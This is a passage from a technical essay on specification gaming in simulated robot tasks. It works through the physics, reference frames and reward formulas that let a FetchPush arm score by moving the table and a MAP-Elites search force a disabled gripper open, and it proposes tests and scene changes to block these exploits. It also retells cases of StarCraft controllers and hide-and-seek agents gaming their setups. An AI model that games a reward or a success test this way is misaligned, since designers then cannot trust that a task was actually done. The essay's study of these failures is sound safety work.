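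Another MAP-Elites experiment shows how much the classification depends on what the researchers wanted. Cully and colleagues used the algorithm to collect walking styles for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage. Their grid sorted these styles by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell for 0% contact by all feet would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

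As in the gripper experiment, the researchers thought that the robot had lost its only means of doing something, and the search found another. But Lehman and colleagues list elbow walking among the valid solutions that exceeded expectations, while they write that the forced grasp undermined the experimenters' intent. Elbow walking is useful to someone who wants robots to survive damage, and a forced grasp would be just as useful to someone who wanted a robot to keep working with a broken gripper. It was a failure here only because the researchers had meant to see what the arm could do without grasping.

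## What holds a table or a finger still in a simulator

People call a simulated table "fixed" in four situations. The table may have no joint. It may have a joint but be so heavy or so strongly damped that it hardly moves. It may be held only by friction with the floor. Or its designer may expect that nothing will push it. An arm can't move a table that has no joint, but it can move the others with enough force or time.

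"Disabled" can also mean different things for a gripper, from receiving no commands to having its fingers rigidly fixed to the hand. Which one applies determines whether a blow can open the fingers.

### A table without a joint

In URDF, a common file format for robots, joints connect the parts. According to MuJoCo's *Modeling* guide, a joint in MuJoCo's own format only adds ways for a body to move, and a body without one is "welded to its parent". A table in a MuJoCo scene is therefore fixed unless it has a joint.

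In *body_interaction.py*, an example program for mujoco_py, two motors drive a red ball sideways with up to 20 newtons. The scene also contains a one-kilogram cylinder with two slide joints and a 100-gram box. The ball can push the cylinder but not the box, even though the box is ten times lighter, because the box has no joints.

The box stays still because it has no joint, not because of its weight or friction. Going by the coordinates in the file, its underside is half a centimetre above the floor, and even gravity can't move it.

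The arm moved the table in FetchPush-v0, so the table can't have been built like this box. But Chopra doesn't report what resisted the arm.

### Heavy, damped and friction-held tables

A large mass makes a table slow to start moving, but it doesn't hold the table in place. If an arm pushes with a steady force F on a table of mass M, and nothing else resists, then after time t the table has moved

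distance = F × t² / (2 × M).

If the arm pushes with 50 newtons for a whole two-second attempt (an invented figure, like the others in this example), a 200-kilogram table moves 50 centimetres. A two-tonne table moves 5 centimetres, which equals the success test's tolerance. The table would have to weigh more than 100 tonnes to move less than a millimetre.

A 100-tonne table is easy to make in a simulator, where mass is a number in a file. But that number can be wrong without anyone noticing. In another pushing task, the object that the arm pushes was no denser than air until the Farama Foundation corrected it.

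Damping is a resisting force that grows with speed. A steady push of force F brings a damped table to a steady speed of F / b, where b is the damping coefficient. With b at 1,000 newtons per metre per second, the same 50-newton push moves the table at about 5 centimetres per second, or roughly 10 centimetres over the attempt. With b at a million, the table moves about a tenth of a millimetre, so it is effectively fixed for this task. But damping doesn't push the table back, so small movements add up unless the program resets its position between attempts.

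Friction holds a loose table in place on the floor only up to a certain sideways force. For a 20-kilogram table with a friction coefficient of 0.5, that force is about 98 newtons.

This affects how an arm could move such a table. Suppose the gripper presses down on the table top with force N and tries to drag it along. The drag can't exceed μ × N, but pressing down also strengthens the table's grip on the floor, which can now resist with up to

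μ × (M × g + N).

If μ is the same in both places, friction with the floor holds the table still however hard the gripper presses down. Pushing the block harder doesn't help either, because a one-kilogram block drags the table with at most 4.9 newtons. So if only friction with the floor held the FetchPush table in place, the arm most likely pushed against an edge or a side. If the table was on a slide joint with little resistance, dragging the top would have been enough.

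### Tables that nobody expects to move

A table can also have a joint with almost no resistance and still look fixed in every test its designer runs, because nothing has pushed it yet. The designer may not even know the joint is there.

The Fetch robot's base appears to have joints, although Farama states that it "will always be fixed" at 0.405, 0.48 and 0 metres along the room's three axes. *reach.py*, the code for a related task in which the robot only has to move its gripper to a target, sets starting positions for three joints called slide0, slide1 and slide2. These positions are 0.4049, 0.48 and 0, which match the base's location. The joint names suggest that the base can slide in three directions and that something else, such as very strong damping, keeps it in place.

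This shows that the people who built these scenes sometimes put joints on a part they thought of as fixed. They may have built the table the same way, though this doesn't prove it.

A part can also stop being fixed when someone copies a scene from one simulator to another. In *gym*, cpackard converted the Fetch tasks from MuJoCo to PyBullet, another physics simulator, and listed the remaining faults. The body marking the target could not be fixed in place, and some forceful actions made the robot break down because not all of its constraints had loaded correctly. In SAPIEN, a third simulator, fixing a part can take an explicit instruction, such as the line "fix_root_link = True", which fixes the base of the robot arm in the *Basic Manipulation* tutorial.

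### Soft constraints

A simulator often holds things in place with constraints, such as "this joint stays at zero" or "these two surfaces don't overlap". MuJoCo's constraints are soft. They act like very stiff springs, so even a locked part moves slightly under any load.

A number called the impedance, d, sets how strong a constraint is. It lies between 0 and 1, and MuJoCo caps it at 0.9999, so no constraint is perfectly rigid. By default, d is 0.9 when the constraint is exactly satisfied and rises to 0.95 once the error reaches a millimetre. When d is constant, a constraint under a steady load comes to rest with an error of

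r = a × (1 − d) × T² × z².

Here a is the acceleration the load would cause without the constraint, T is a time constant (0.02 seconds by default), and z is a damping ratio (1 by default).

A 10-newton push would accelerate an unconstrained 100-gram finger at 100 metres per second squared. If a constraint with an impedance d of 0.95 holds the finger shut, the same push opens it by 100 × 0.05 × 0.0004 = 0.002 metres, or 2 millimetres. A 50-newton push opens it by a centimetre. At the highest impedance MuJoCo allows, the 10-newton push opens it by only 0.004 millimetres.

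Friction is soft as well, so it can let a part creep under a push that is below the threshold. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* describes an extra calculation that suppresses this slip, but it is off by default. For a steady creep at speed v, the guide's equation for a constraint reduces to

d × b × v = (1 − d) × a,

where b now stands for the damping of the constraint, about 105 per second with the default settings. Suppose a 20-kilogram table is on a slide joint whose friction can resist 98 newtons, and an arm pushes it with half of that. Without friction the table would accelerate at 2.45 metres per second squared. With d at 0.9, it creeps at about 2.6 millimetres per second, or 5 millimetres in a two-second attempt.

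That much creep is too little to solve FetchPush, where the target is usually much farther away. Creep alone therefore can't explain Chopra's report unless the table kept its shifted position from one attempt to the next. A body with no joint doesn't creep, because it has no joint position for a load to change.

### Five ways to disable a finger

The mildest way to disable a gripper is to leave it out of the list of actions. The policy then can't command the fingers, but their motor could still either hold them in place or be left limp. UniROS's *UR5e — Push*, which documents a similar pushing task for a different arm, states both that the gripper is not among the actions and that it is "held closed throughout", so it works as a flat paddle.

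In MuJoCo, a designer can switch off a joint's motor by disabling its actuator group. The motor then produces no force, but the joint can still move, as OSCAR-6's dead main joint did. The ball in *body_interaction.py* has a vertical slide joint with no motor. It starts more than a metre above the floor, with only light damping to slow its fall. If something knocks open a finger whose motor is off, friction in the joint may resist, but nothing drives the finger shut again.

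A designer can also leave the motor on and set it to hold the fingers closed. A position motor acts like a spring, pulling harder the farther the joint is from its set position, usually up to some limit. The code in *Manipulator Agnostic Gripper Control for Reinforcement Learning*, a user's post about MuJoCo, sets this limit to 10 for the motors that turn a simulated hand, which means 10 newton-metres of torque because the joints rotate. A push that exceeds the limit moves the joint, whatever position the motor is set to hold.

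Such a motor can also be much weaker than it looks. In *Hand-E Robotiq Gripper in MuJoCo*, another user asks for help with a simulated gripper that moved to the right positions but pressed on obstacles with only about 0.8 newtons. The problem would not have shown while the gripper moved through empty air. If each finger pressed that hard and the friction coefficient were 0.5, the gripper could carry about 80 grams.

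Another method is to let the fingers move but reset the position of each finger joint to zero at regular intervals. This works better when the intervals are short. Suppose a net force of 10 newtons pushes a 100-gram finger open. The finger moves 0.4 millimetres in one simulator step of 0.002 seconds, so resetting its position and speed after every step keeps it practically shut. If the program resets it only after each action, which lasts 20 steps in the Fetch tasks, the finger has time to move about 8 centimetres. The reset may then put the finger inside a box that has entered the gap, and the simulator would throw the two apart as it corrected the overlap.

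The most reliable way to hold a finger still is to remove its joint, so that the finger becomes part of the hand and no impact can open it. A constraint that holds the joint at zero is less reliable because it is soft, so the finger can still move by the amounts calculated above.

The fingers in the gripper experiment opened when they hit the box, which rules out the last of these methods in its strict form. They also stayed open around the box while the arm carried it, so it is very unlikely that a program reset them after every step. The researchers could have left the gripper out of the controller's commands, switched its motor off or told a weak motor to hold it shut, and the published account fits any of the three.

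### How hard the arm must hit the box

Here is an illustrative calculation of what it takes to force the fingers open. None of the numbers come from the experiment. Two fingers each resist with at most 10 newtons, and each has to open 2.5 centimetres to make room for a box 5 centimetres wide. Work is force times distance, so the most it can take is

2 × 10 × 0.025 = 0.5 joules.

That is about the energy needed to lift a 100-gram box by half a metre. If the fingers behave like springs and the force reaches 10 newtons only when they are fully open, the work is half as much.

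Now suppose the moving arm acts at the gripper like a mass of 2 kilograms. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × v², so it carries 0.5 joules when

v = √0.5 ≈ 0.7 metres per second.

This is an ordinary speed for a robot arm. The shape of the fingertips doesn't change the result, apart from energy lost to friction, because a shallow wedge needs less force over a longer distance.

However, the calculation assumes that the box stays in place while the fingers wedge around it. A loose box would slide away when the fingers hit it, because only its inertia and its friction with the table resist the motion. For a 100-gram box on a surface with μ = 0.5, that friction is only about half a newton.

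If we ignore that friction, the energy available to open the fingers comes from the difference in speed between the arm and the box, and depends on their combined "reduced mass":

(2 × 0.1) / (2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.095 kilograms.

At 0.7 metres per second this gives only 0.024 joules, about a twentieth of the 0.5 joules the fingers need. The rest of the arm's energy remains as kinetic energy of the arm and box moving together. The arm would have to hit the box at about 3.2 metres per second to supply the full 0.5 joules.

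The arm could still force the fingers open if the box were heavier, if something behind it stopped it from sliding away, or if the fingers were weaker. If each finger resists with only one newton, the work needed to open them falls to 0.05 joules, and the arm can force them open around a loose 100-gram box at about one metre per second. The account of the experiment mentions a fast sweep but no obstacle behind the box, so weak fingers seem the most likely of these explanations. But this is a guess without knowing the speed of the sweep or the mass of the box.

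### What kept the box in the grip

Once the fingers were open, something still had to press them against the box. The simplest explanation is a closing force. If a motor is holding the gripper shut and a box gets between the fingers, the motor keeps pushing them together and squeezes the box. Real grippers can work this way too. Mecademic, which makes small robots, explains in its manual that if an object stops its gripper from reaching the commanded opening, the fingers keep pressing towards that opening with a set force. In the example above, two fingers that each press with 10 newtons could carry about a kilogram at μ = 0.5. A spring in the finger joints would also press them against the box, without a motor.

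Friction in the finger joints could also hold a box. A box wedged tightly between the fingers pushes them outwards, but joint friction can stop them from opening farther, so they press back on the box with equal force. If a jolt opens the fingers slightly, though, nothing closes them again, and the box becomes loose. In a simulator with soft friction, the fingers may also creep outwards until they no longer press on the box.

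According to the account, the gripper held the box firmly and could move it to a broad range of positions. This makes a closing force more likely, since a grip that relied on joint friction would probably have failed during some of those movements. But the account doesn't mention a motor or a spring, and very stiff joints in a simulator with little creep could also have held the box.

If a closing force held the gripper shut before the collision, that force also made the grasp possible. A completely limp gripper would have been easier to force open but much worse at holding anything.

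### How the Fetch fingers are locked

OpenAI disabled the gripper in FetchPush for the same reason as the researchers in Paris. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* says the fingers are "locked to prevent grasping". "Locked" suggests something stronger than a missing command, and the code partly supports that reading.

The program ignores the number in the policy's action that would open and close the gripper. Separately, *reach.py* locks the gripper by turning on a setting called "block_gripper", which it passes to the code that the Fetch tasks share.

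The disabled gripper in FetchPush still has its finger joints. Farama's documentation lists the position and speed of each finger joint in the observation, and those readings would be pointless if the fingers had been welded to the hand. That leaves three ways the simulator could hold the fingers closed: a motor, a constraint, or a program that keeps resetting the joints to zero. All three could let the fingers move a little under a hard enough blow, and a reset that happened only once per action could let them move a lot.

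The disabled gripper in Paris also kept its finger joints, and the box could still force them open. The Fetch lock may be stronger. OpenAI mentions no forced grasps in FetchPush, but this is weak evidence, because a search for variety like the one in the Paris experiment would test the lock much harder.

The table below lists what is known about each part. It includes the Fetch fingers for comparison, although there is no report of anything forcing them open.

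| Part | Why it seemed fixed | What actually held it | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in FetchPush-v0 | The task is to push a block across it | Unknown; it must have had a joint, so mass, damping or friction may have resisted the arm | The arm; where it pushed is unknown |
| Fingers of the disabled gripper | The controller could not open or close them | Unknown; they had joints, and a motor, a spring or friction probably resisted the blow | The box, when the arm swept the gripper into it |
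| Fingers in the current FetchPush | The program locks them closed | A lock in the software that leaves the joints in place; its type is unknown | No reported movement |

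## The reference frame in which the goal is measured

Moving the table in FetchPush helped the arm only because of where the target was. If the target had been a spot on the table top that moved with the table, carrying the block along would have brought it no closer. The difference lies in the goal's reference frame, which is the origin and axes from which a program measures positions. Three frames matter for an arm at a table:

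- The world frame has its origin at a fixed point in the simulated room. In Gazebo, a simulator that many robotics projects use, its axes point east, north and up by default, according to Gazebo's *frame reference*.
- The table frame has its origin at a point on the table, such as a corner, and moves with the table.
- The robot-base frame has its origin at the foot of the robot, and moves if the base does.

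When only the arm and the block move, these frames differ by constant offsets. UniROS's *VX300S — Push*, which documents a simulated pushing task, gives the cube's starting point as 0.25, 0 and 0.015 metres in the robot-base frame and 0.45, 0 and 0.795 metres in the world frame. The robot's base is therefore 20 cm along the world frame's first axis and 78 cm up. The distance from the cube to a target is the same in both frames.

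### World-frame and table-frame distance

Let T be the table's position in the room and p the block's position on the table, measured from the table's own origin. As long as the table doesn't turn, the block's position in the room is

b = T + p.

A designer can define the target as a fixed place in the room, g, or as a fixed spot on the table, q. The distance from block to target is then one of these:

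world-frame distance = |T + p − g|

table-frame distance = |p − q|

The bars stand for straight-line length. An ordinary push across a still table changes only p, and it shortens both distances equally.

When the table moves, the world-frame distance stays the same if the block keeps its place in the room while the table slides underneath it, because T and p change by opposite amounts. If the block rides on the table instead, p doesn't change, so the table-frame distance stays the same however far the table moves.

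The goal is measured relative to the object the target moves with, even if the program subtracts positions in a different frame. Suppose a block and a target spot on the table have positions p and q relative to the table, and a program adds the table's position T to convert both to room coordinates before subtracting. The result is |(T + p) − (T + q)| = |p − q|, the table-frame distance. A code comment that positions are "in world frame" therefore doesn't show that the target is fixed in the room.

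### A table that moves 16 centimetres

Suppose the target is 20 cm ahead of the block and the tolerance is 5 cm. The comparison below shows the final distance between the block and the target after two motions of the table. In one, the block sticks to the table and the arm moves the table 16 cm forward. In the other, there is no friction and the arm pulls the table 16 cm backward under the block.

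| | Target fixed in the room | Target fixed to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Block sticks, table moves 16 cm forward | 4 cm, success | 20 cm, failure |
| No friction, table moves 16 cm backward | 20 cm, failure | 4 cm, success |

When the table moves forward, it carries the block 16 cm towards a target in the room. A target on the table also moves forward 16 cm, so the block gets no closer to it. When the table moves backward without friction between it and the block, the block stays where it was in the room, but the target on the table moves back to within 4 cm of the block.

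Each frame therefore rewards a different table motion. Attaching the target to the table in FetchPush would stop the arm from earning reward by moving the table to carry the block to the target, but the arm could then earn reward by moving the table to bring the target to the block. It wouldn't have to push the block in either case, so changing the frame alone doesn't fix the problem.

### When the block rides along

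Real tables have some friction, so it's worth working out when the block sticks. To keep up with a table that has acceleration a, a block of mass m needs a force of m × a. On a level table, friction can supply at most μ × m × g. The mass cancels, which leaves the no-slip condition:

a ≤ μ × g.

The condition applies to braking as well as to speeding up. The University of Central Florida's *Applications of Newton's Laws*, a physics textbook chapter, works through the same problem with a 50-kilogram crate on a truck. The coefficient of static friction, which applies until the crate slips, is 0.4, so friction can supply up to 196 newtons. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the crate needs 100 newtons and moves with the truck. At 5 metres per second squared, it would need 250 newtons, so it slips.

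This condition is easy to satisfy in a two-second attempt. The quickest way to move the table a distance s without slipping, starting and ending at rest, is to accelerate at the limit for half the distance and brake at the limit for the other half. That takes

t = 2 × √(s / (μ × g)).

The textbook gives a static coefficient of 0.5 for wood on wood, so a wooden table could carry a wooden block 16 cm in about 0.36 seconds without the block slipping. For Teflon on steel, the coefficient is only 0.04, but the trip would still take less than 1.3 seconds. The arm would have to move the slippery table in FetchSlide more gently. Because MuJoCo's friction is soft, a block that should stick would creep, but only by a millimetre or two over such a short trip.

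A block that slips still moves relative to the room. Once the crate is sliding on the truck, the friction coefficient drops to 0.3, but friction still accelerates the crate forward at 2.94 metres per second squared. By the time the truck has moved 16 cm, the crate has moved 9.4 cm forward relative to the ground and 6.6 cm backward relative to the truck bed.

This means that an arm could move a block along a table top without touching it, even with ordinary friction. With the crate's coefficients, it could speed the table up gently over 12 cm until table and block are moving at 0.97 metres per second, then stop the table dead. The block would slide on for

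0.97² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.8) = 0.16 metres.

The block would end up 4 cm from a target that was 20 cm ahead of it on the table top. If the arm then eased the table back by 12 cm, the block would also be 4 cm from a target fixed in the room. A success test that required both distances to be under 5 cm would count this as solved. The test guarantees that the table finishes less than 10 cm from where it started, because the table's displacement can't exceed the sum of the two errors. But it doesn't limit how the table moves in between. This maneuver would probably be much harder to learn than sliding the table, since it needs a sudden stop at the correct speed.

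### Turning tables and moving robots

A table can also turn. If it turns through an angle θ about a vertical axis and the block sticks, a block at distance r from the axis moves

2 × r × sin(θ/2)

in a straight line from its old place to its new one. For a block 60 cm from the axis, a turn of 15 degrees gives about 16 cm, as much as the slide in the example. A table on a hinge could therefore bring a block to some targets in the room, though only those near the arc it sweeps. Turning doesn't change the distance between two points on the table, so it wouldn't help with a target attached to the table unless the block slipped.

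An arm that could lift one side of the table could slide the block across the table top, which can shorten the distance in both frames. A block at rest starts to slide when the tangent of the slope angle exceeds the static friction coefficient, which for μ = 0.5 happens at about 27 degrees.

The robot-base frame adds nothing new as long as the base can't move, since it then differs from the world frame by a constant. But if the base can move, a target defined in that frame moves too. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, a lesson on training simulated robots, contains an example. The task is to bring part of a robot to a target position, and the code works out the error in four steps:

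1. It reads the target's coordinates relative to the robot's base.
2. It combines them with the base's current position and rotation to get the target's coordinates in the room.
3. It reads the current room coordinates of the chosen part of the robot.
4. It returns the distance between the two.

The subtraction happens in room coordinates, but the target moves with the base because the second step uses the base's current position. The target rotation in NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Results* likewise turns with the base.

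A target that moves with the robot is a sensible choice for reaching, because the robot can't bring its hand closer to the target by driving forward. It would be a poor choice for pushing a block with a robot on wheels. If the target started 20 cm beyond the block, the robot could back away by 16 cm and bring the target within 4 cm of the block without moving the block.

### The frame in FetchPush

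In FetchPush the target is fixed in the room. Farama gives the gripper's starting position in global coordinates (the world frame) as 1.3419 and 0.7491 metres along the room's two horizontal axes. The target lies within a 30 cm square centred on that point, between about 1.19 and 1.49 metres along one axis and between 0.60 and 0.90 metres along the other. The calculation doesn't use the table's position.

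The block's position comes from a marker called object0. Farama lists this marker's coordinates as global in the policy's observation, and the success test uses the same marker. If the table moved during an attempt, the target's coordinates would stay the same, and a block on the table would move with it, either closer to the target or farther away.

Version 0, which Chopra used, very likely worked the same way. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's 2018 report, describes the goal as three numbers that give the object's desired position, and doesn't mention measuring them from the table. Chopra's result is further evidence, since moving the table is an easy way to succeed if the target is fixed in the room and the block sticks to the table. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the list doesn't record whether the block moved with the table or the table slid under it.

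A designer can fix the target relative to the room without deliberately choosing to. MuJoCo's *Computation* explains that the simulator calculates every object's global position before it computes any forces, so those positions are already available. MuJoCo's position sensor, framepos, also gives global coordinates unless the designer names another object to measure from. MotrixSim's *Frame Sensor*, from the documentation of a different simulator, shows that naming a reference object means adding two settings to the scene file, one for the object's type and one for its name.

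A designer can also attach a target to the table with MuJoCo's insidesite sensor, which returns 1 if a chosen object is inside a marked volume and 0 otherwise. If the volume is fixed to the table top, the sensor tests for success in the table frame without a distance formula.

### "Target point on the table"

The "target point on the table" in *Goal Misgeneralisation* could be a fixed place in the room or a spot that moves with the table, like a painted cross.

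A block can ride the table to the target only if the target is a fixed place in the room. If the target were a cross painted on the table, a block that stuck to the table would stay the same distance from it, and the arm would get no reward for moving the table. To bring the block closer to the cross by moving the table, the arm would have had to slide the table under the block or shake the block along it, and none of the accounts describes that.

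OpenAI's report has the same ambiguity, since it defines the task as moving a box to "a target location on the table". If the table stays still, a fixed point in the room and a spot on the table are the same place throughout the attempt, so anyone who expected it to stay still had no reason to be more exact. A clearer description of the score would be "the distance between the box and a fixed point in the room, chosen at the height of the table top".

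### How the rewards inherit the frame

The choice between sparse and dense rewards doesn't affect which table motion is rewarded. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* requires the reward in all multi-goal tasks to be a function of the achieved goal, the desired goal and any extra information. In FetchPush, both rewards use only the distance between the achieved and desired goals, so both depend on the frame in which those goals are measured.

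In the example, moving the table 16 cm forward with the block stuck to it raises the dense reward from −0.20 to −0.04 per action, and the sparse reward from −1 to 0. If the target were attached to the table, the same motion would leave the rewards at −0.20 and −1.

More elaborate formulas have the same limitation. In UniROS's pushing task for the UR5e arm, the dense reward is −2 times the distance, plus 20 when the cube is within tolerance and minus 0.5 for every step. With a target fixed in the room, the table motion in the example would raise the reward from −0.9 to 19.42. The formula also penalizes exceeding the joint limits and attempting movements that the safety check rejects, but it doesn't penalize moving the table.

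The NVIDIA lesson adds a second reward, 1 − tanh(d / s), where d is the distance and s is a scale that the designer chooses. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, so the reward is most sensitive to changes in d when d is small. For a pushing task with s set to 10 cm, the reward would be about 0.04 at a distance of 20 cm and 0.62 at 4 cm. The curve affects how quickly a policy learns, but moving the table to shorten d still increases the reward.

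HER also uses the frame in which the goal is measured, because it copies its substitute targets from the achieved goal. In the table frame, a block that rode 12 cm on the table would have the same coordinates as before, so relabelling that attempt would be as uninformative as relabelling one in which the arm missed the block. HER would learn from attempts in which the block slid across the table top, whether the gripper pushed it or the table jerked beneath it.

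### How current tasks document their frames

Farama's description of FetchPush is fairly clear, although readers have to combine the observation list with the explanation of how the target is chosen. UniROS documents two pushing tasks with similar cubes, and readers have to infer more from those descriptions.

In the UR5e task, the robot has its own stand beside the table. UniROS gives the cube's starting point in world coordinates but its observed position in the robot-base frame. The achieved and desired goals use the "same coordinate frame", which the page doesn't name. It appears to be the world frame, because the targets are 0.785 to 0.80 metres high and the cube starts at a height of 0.795 metres in world coordinates. A robot-base frame with its origin on the floor would also fit these heights. In either frame, if the stand is fixed, the target would stay in place when the table slid.

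In the VX300S task, the robot is mounted on the table, and UniROS states that targets are in the robot-base frame. If the mount attaches the robot to the table, the base moves with the table and the target probably does too. But a scene's author could instead fix the base to the room at table height, so that it only looks mounted. Even if the robot is attached to the table, the target would not move with it if the program converted positions with the constant offset of 20 and 78 cm instead of the base's current position.

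A proper mount would also make the table harder for the arm to move. When an arm pushes on the table it is mounted on, its base pushes the table the other way with equal force, so a steady push doesn't move the table. The arm would have to jerk itself along, as OSCAR-6 did.

| Task | Where the documentation places the target | What a sliding table would do to the target |
|---|---|---|
| FetchPush | In the room, near the gripper's starting position | Leave it behind |
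| UR5e pushing | In the same frame as the cube; probably the room | Leave it behind, if the robot's stand is fixed |
| VX300S pushing | In the frame of a robot base mounted on the table | Carry it along only if the base moves with the table and the program tracks the base |

On the real UR5e, a camera finds the cube, and the user can set an option to convert the camera's reading into a chosen frame, such as the robot's base. The option is empty by default. If the reading and the target were in different frames, the arm would keep missing by the same amount, which someone would probably notice quickly. A target attached to the wrong object is harder to notice, because every distance is correct until that object moves.

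### How much the frame explains

The reference frame helps to explain the table case, but it wasn't enough on its own to cause the behaviour. If the block moved with the table to the target, as the reports suggest, the behaviour was rewarded only because the table could move, the target stayed fixed in the room, and friction was strong enough to carry the block.

Some of these changes work better than others, though. Attaching the target to the table removes the reward for carrying the block but creates one for sliding the table under it. Removing friction makes ordinary pushing harder to control, because the block no longer stops by itself. Fixing the table in place prevents both table motions in the example and makes the choice between the room and the table top irrelevant. The movable table is therefore the more basic fault, and the reference frame determined how the arm could exploit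 it.

The choice of reference frame did not cause the forced grasp. When the arm carries the box 30 cm across a still table, the box moves 30 cm relative to the room, the table and the robot's base. A MAP-Elites grid based on any of these frames would have the same cells with different labels, and the grasp would fill the same cells.

In a frame attached to the gripper, a firmly held box would keep the same position, so every successful carry would land in roughly the same cell and the search would gain little by grasping. But the grid would then no longer show where on the table the box ended up, which would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The world, table and robot-base frames could not exclude grasping, because a push and a grasp that leave the box in the same place produce the same final coordinates in each frame.

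## Building and checking a scene so that fixed parts stay fixed

A designer who wants a table to stay put can build it so that it can't move, count an attempt as failed if it moves, or subtract reward when it moves. The same options exist for the fingers of a disabled gripper. Failing the attempt or subtracting reward could have discouraged moving the table and forcing the gripper open, but only a change to the simulated scene makes those actions impossible.

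*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about unexpected behaviour, describes a team that trained controllers to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The controllers learned to run out of the area in which they commanded their units, which handed the units over to the game's fairly competent built-in AI. The researchers could have subtracted reward for leaving the area. Instead, they changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over, which removed the reason to leave.

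### Building the part so that it can't move

Removing the table's joint in FetchPush-v0 would have stopped the arm from moving it, whatever the reward or the target's coordinate frame. ManiSkill's *Simulation and Robotics 101*, a guide to a current simulator for robot learning, distinguishes dynamic objects, which move when something pushes them, from kinematic and static ones, which don't. Dynamic objects still collide with kinematic and static ones, which take less memory and run faster. Designers often make walls, floors and cabinets kinematic or static. A static object can't change position once the scene has loaded, so a kinematic table is better for a designer who wants to vary its height between attempts.

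InternRobotics, another simulation project, offers a type of object that robots can't grasp or move, and its documentation gives a table as the example. This type also has no collision response, so a designer should check that a block dropped on such a table lands on it. *Open-Source Reinforcement Learning Environments Implemented in MuJoCo with Franka Manipulator* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem in its pushing task, where the arm pushes the object across the floor.

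Removing the finger joints would also have prevented the forced grasp, but it would have required more changes. The policy in FetchPush receives the position of each finger, so its list of observations would change, and the designer would need separate robot models for pushing and grasping.

That may be why several pushing tasks lock the gripper in some other way. In *panda-gym* (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021), a set of tasks modelled on OpenAI's, the gripper is "blocked closed", and the policy can neither command the fingers nor observe how far apart they are. Xu and colleagues lock the gripper of an arm model with seven arm joints and two finger joints.

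Neither description shows that the fingers would withstand a hard blow. A designer who keeps the finger joints should check the maximum force of any motor that holds them shut. SAPIEN's *PhysX Components* lists this setting as "force_limit".

Removing an object's ability to move is more reliable than blocking its motion with an obstacle. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. On an endless floor, the hiders grabbed a wall to hide behind and ran away forever. The researchers enclosed the floor with walls and added a penalty for going outside them. The hiders later found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A movable table surrounded by posts might get past them in a similar way.

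Removing a joint rules out only the motion that depended on it. An arm with rigid fingers might still trap a box against its own base and drag it along. If the experiment is meant to exclude every kind of carrying, the designer also has to test for carrying.

### Counting the attempt as a failure

A success test can include the restrictions that the original scores left out. Here is one for a task in which an arm has to push a block 5 cm wide to a target, with limits chosen for illustration. At any moment, the attempt counts as solved if:

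- the block is less than 5 cm from the target,
- no corner of the table has been 1 cm or more from its starting place at any time in the attempt, and
- the gap between the fingers has stayed below 1 cm throughout the attempt.

The test measures how far the table's corners move because a table that turns about its centre can carry a block sideways without moving the centre. It uses the largest displacement recorded so far because an arm could move the table, shake the block along it and put the table back before the attempt ends.

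The limits can't be zero, because MuJoCo's soft constraints let a locked finger move slightly. A 1 cm limit on the gap between the fingers allows for that movement but is far too small for a block 5 cm wide. A thin object would need a lower limit, since the fingers could grip a 5 mm plate without failing this test.

In the three invented attempts below, the target is fixed in the room, 20 cm ahead of where the block starts. In the first, the intended push, the closed gripper slides the block 18 cm across the table. In the second, the arm slides the table 16 cm with the block on it. In the third, hitting the block forces the gripper's fingers open, and the arm carries the block 19 cm.

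| | Honest push | Moved table | Forced grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final distance from block to target | 2 cm | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| Largest movement of a table corner | 0.1 cm | 16 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Largest gap between the fingers | 0.2 cm | 0.1 cm | 5 cm |
| Distance test alone | Success | Success | Success |
| Combined test | Success | Failure | Failure |

The forced grasp ranks first of the three by distance alone, and the legitimate push ranks second. The combined test accepts only the legitimate push, but it would have rejected that too if the designer had set the table limit at half a millimetre.

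A test like this would probably have stopped both behaviours from being learned. FetchPush would have given a reward of −1 for every action after the table moved a centimetre. In the gripper experiment, MAP-Elites could have discarded any controller that opened the fingers, so none would have entered the grid or produced offspring.

The test makes learning harder, though. An untrained arm moves erratically, and if it knocks a movable table 2 cm out of place on its third action, the attempt fails whatever it does in the remaining 47. With a jointless table, which can't move, the same knock does no harm. The policy also needs to observe what the test measures, including the table's position, which FetchPush leaves out. Without it, the policy would have no direct way to tell a failed attempt from one that could still succeed.

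If hindsight experience replay (HER) relabels records by the block's position alone, it will still count it as a success when the arm moves the block by moving the table. The designer therefore has to store the table's largest displacement and the largest finger gap with each record, and check both along with the block's position whenever a record is relabelled.

Ending an attempt as soon as the arm breaks a rule can also teach the arm to break it. In the pushing task of Dexsuite, another set of simulated robot tasks, an attempt fails if the arm lifts the cube above a small threshold or moves its tool outside the workspace. A height limit like that would catch a forced grasp that lifted the box, but not one that dragged it along the table. Now suppose a designer ended FetchPush attempts whenever the arm bumped the table. Each action in FetchPush scores −1 while the box is off target, so an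 arm that bumped the table on its fifth action would finish with −5, while one that took 20 actions to push the box to the target would finish with −20. The arm would therefore learn to bump the table immediately. The program can avoid this by letting the attempt continue at −1 per action or by subtracting the whole remaining amount at once.

Current tasks test more than distance. In ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, a pushed cube must be near the goal and still on the table, and a stacked cube must be at rest and no longer held by the gripper. The "still on the table" condition wouldn't catch a moved table, because the cube moves with it. None of the listed conditions limits how far the table moves, which is fine as long as the table is fixed. *ContactExplorer* (2026), a study of robot hands, counts a goal as reached only if the position error is within 7.5 cm and the required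 contacts are present. For one of its opening tasks, the object must also stay within 0.20 radians, or about 11 degrees, of its original orientation.

### Subtracting reward

A penalty leaves the behaviour possible but reduces the reward for it. It is easy to add and lets an arm recover from a small accident, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the reward the arm gains from the behaviour.

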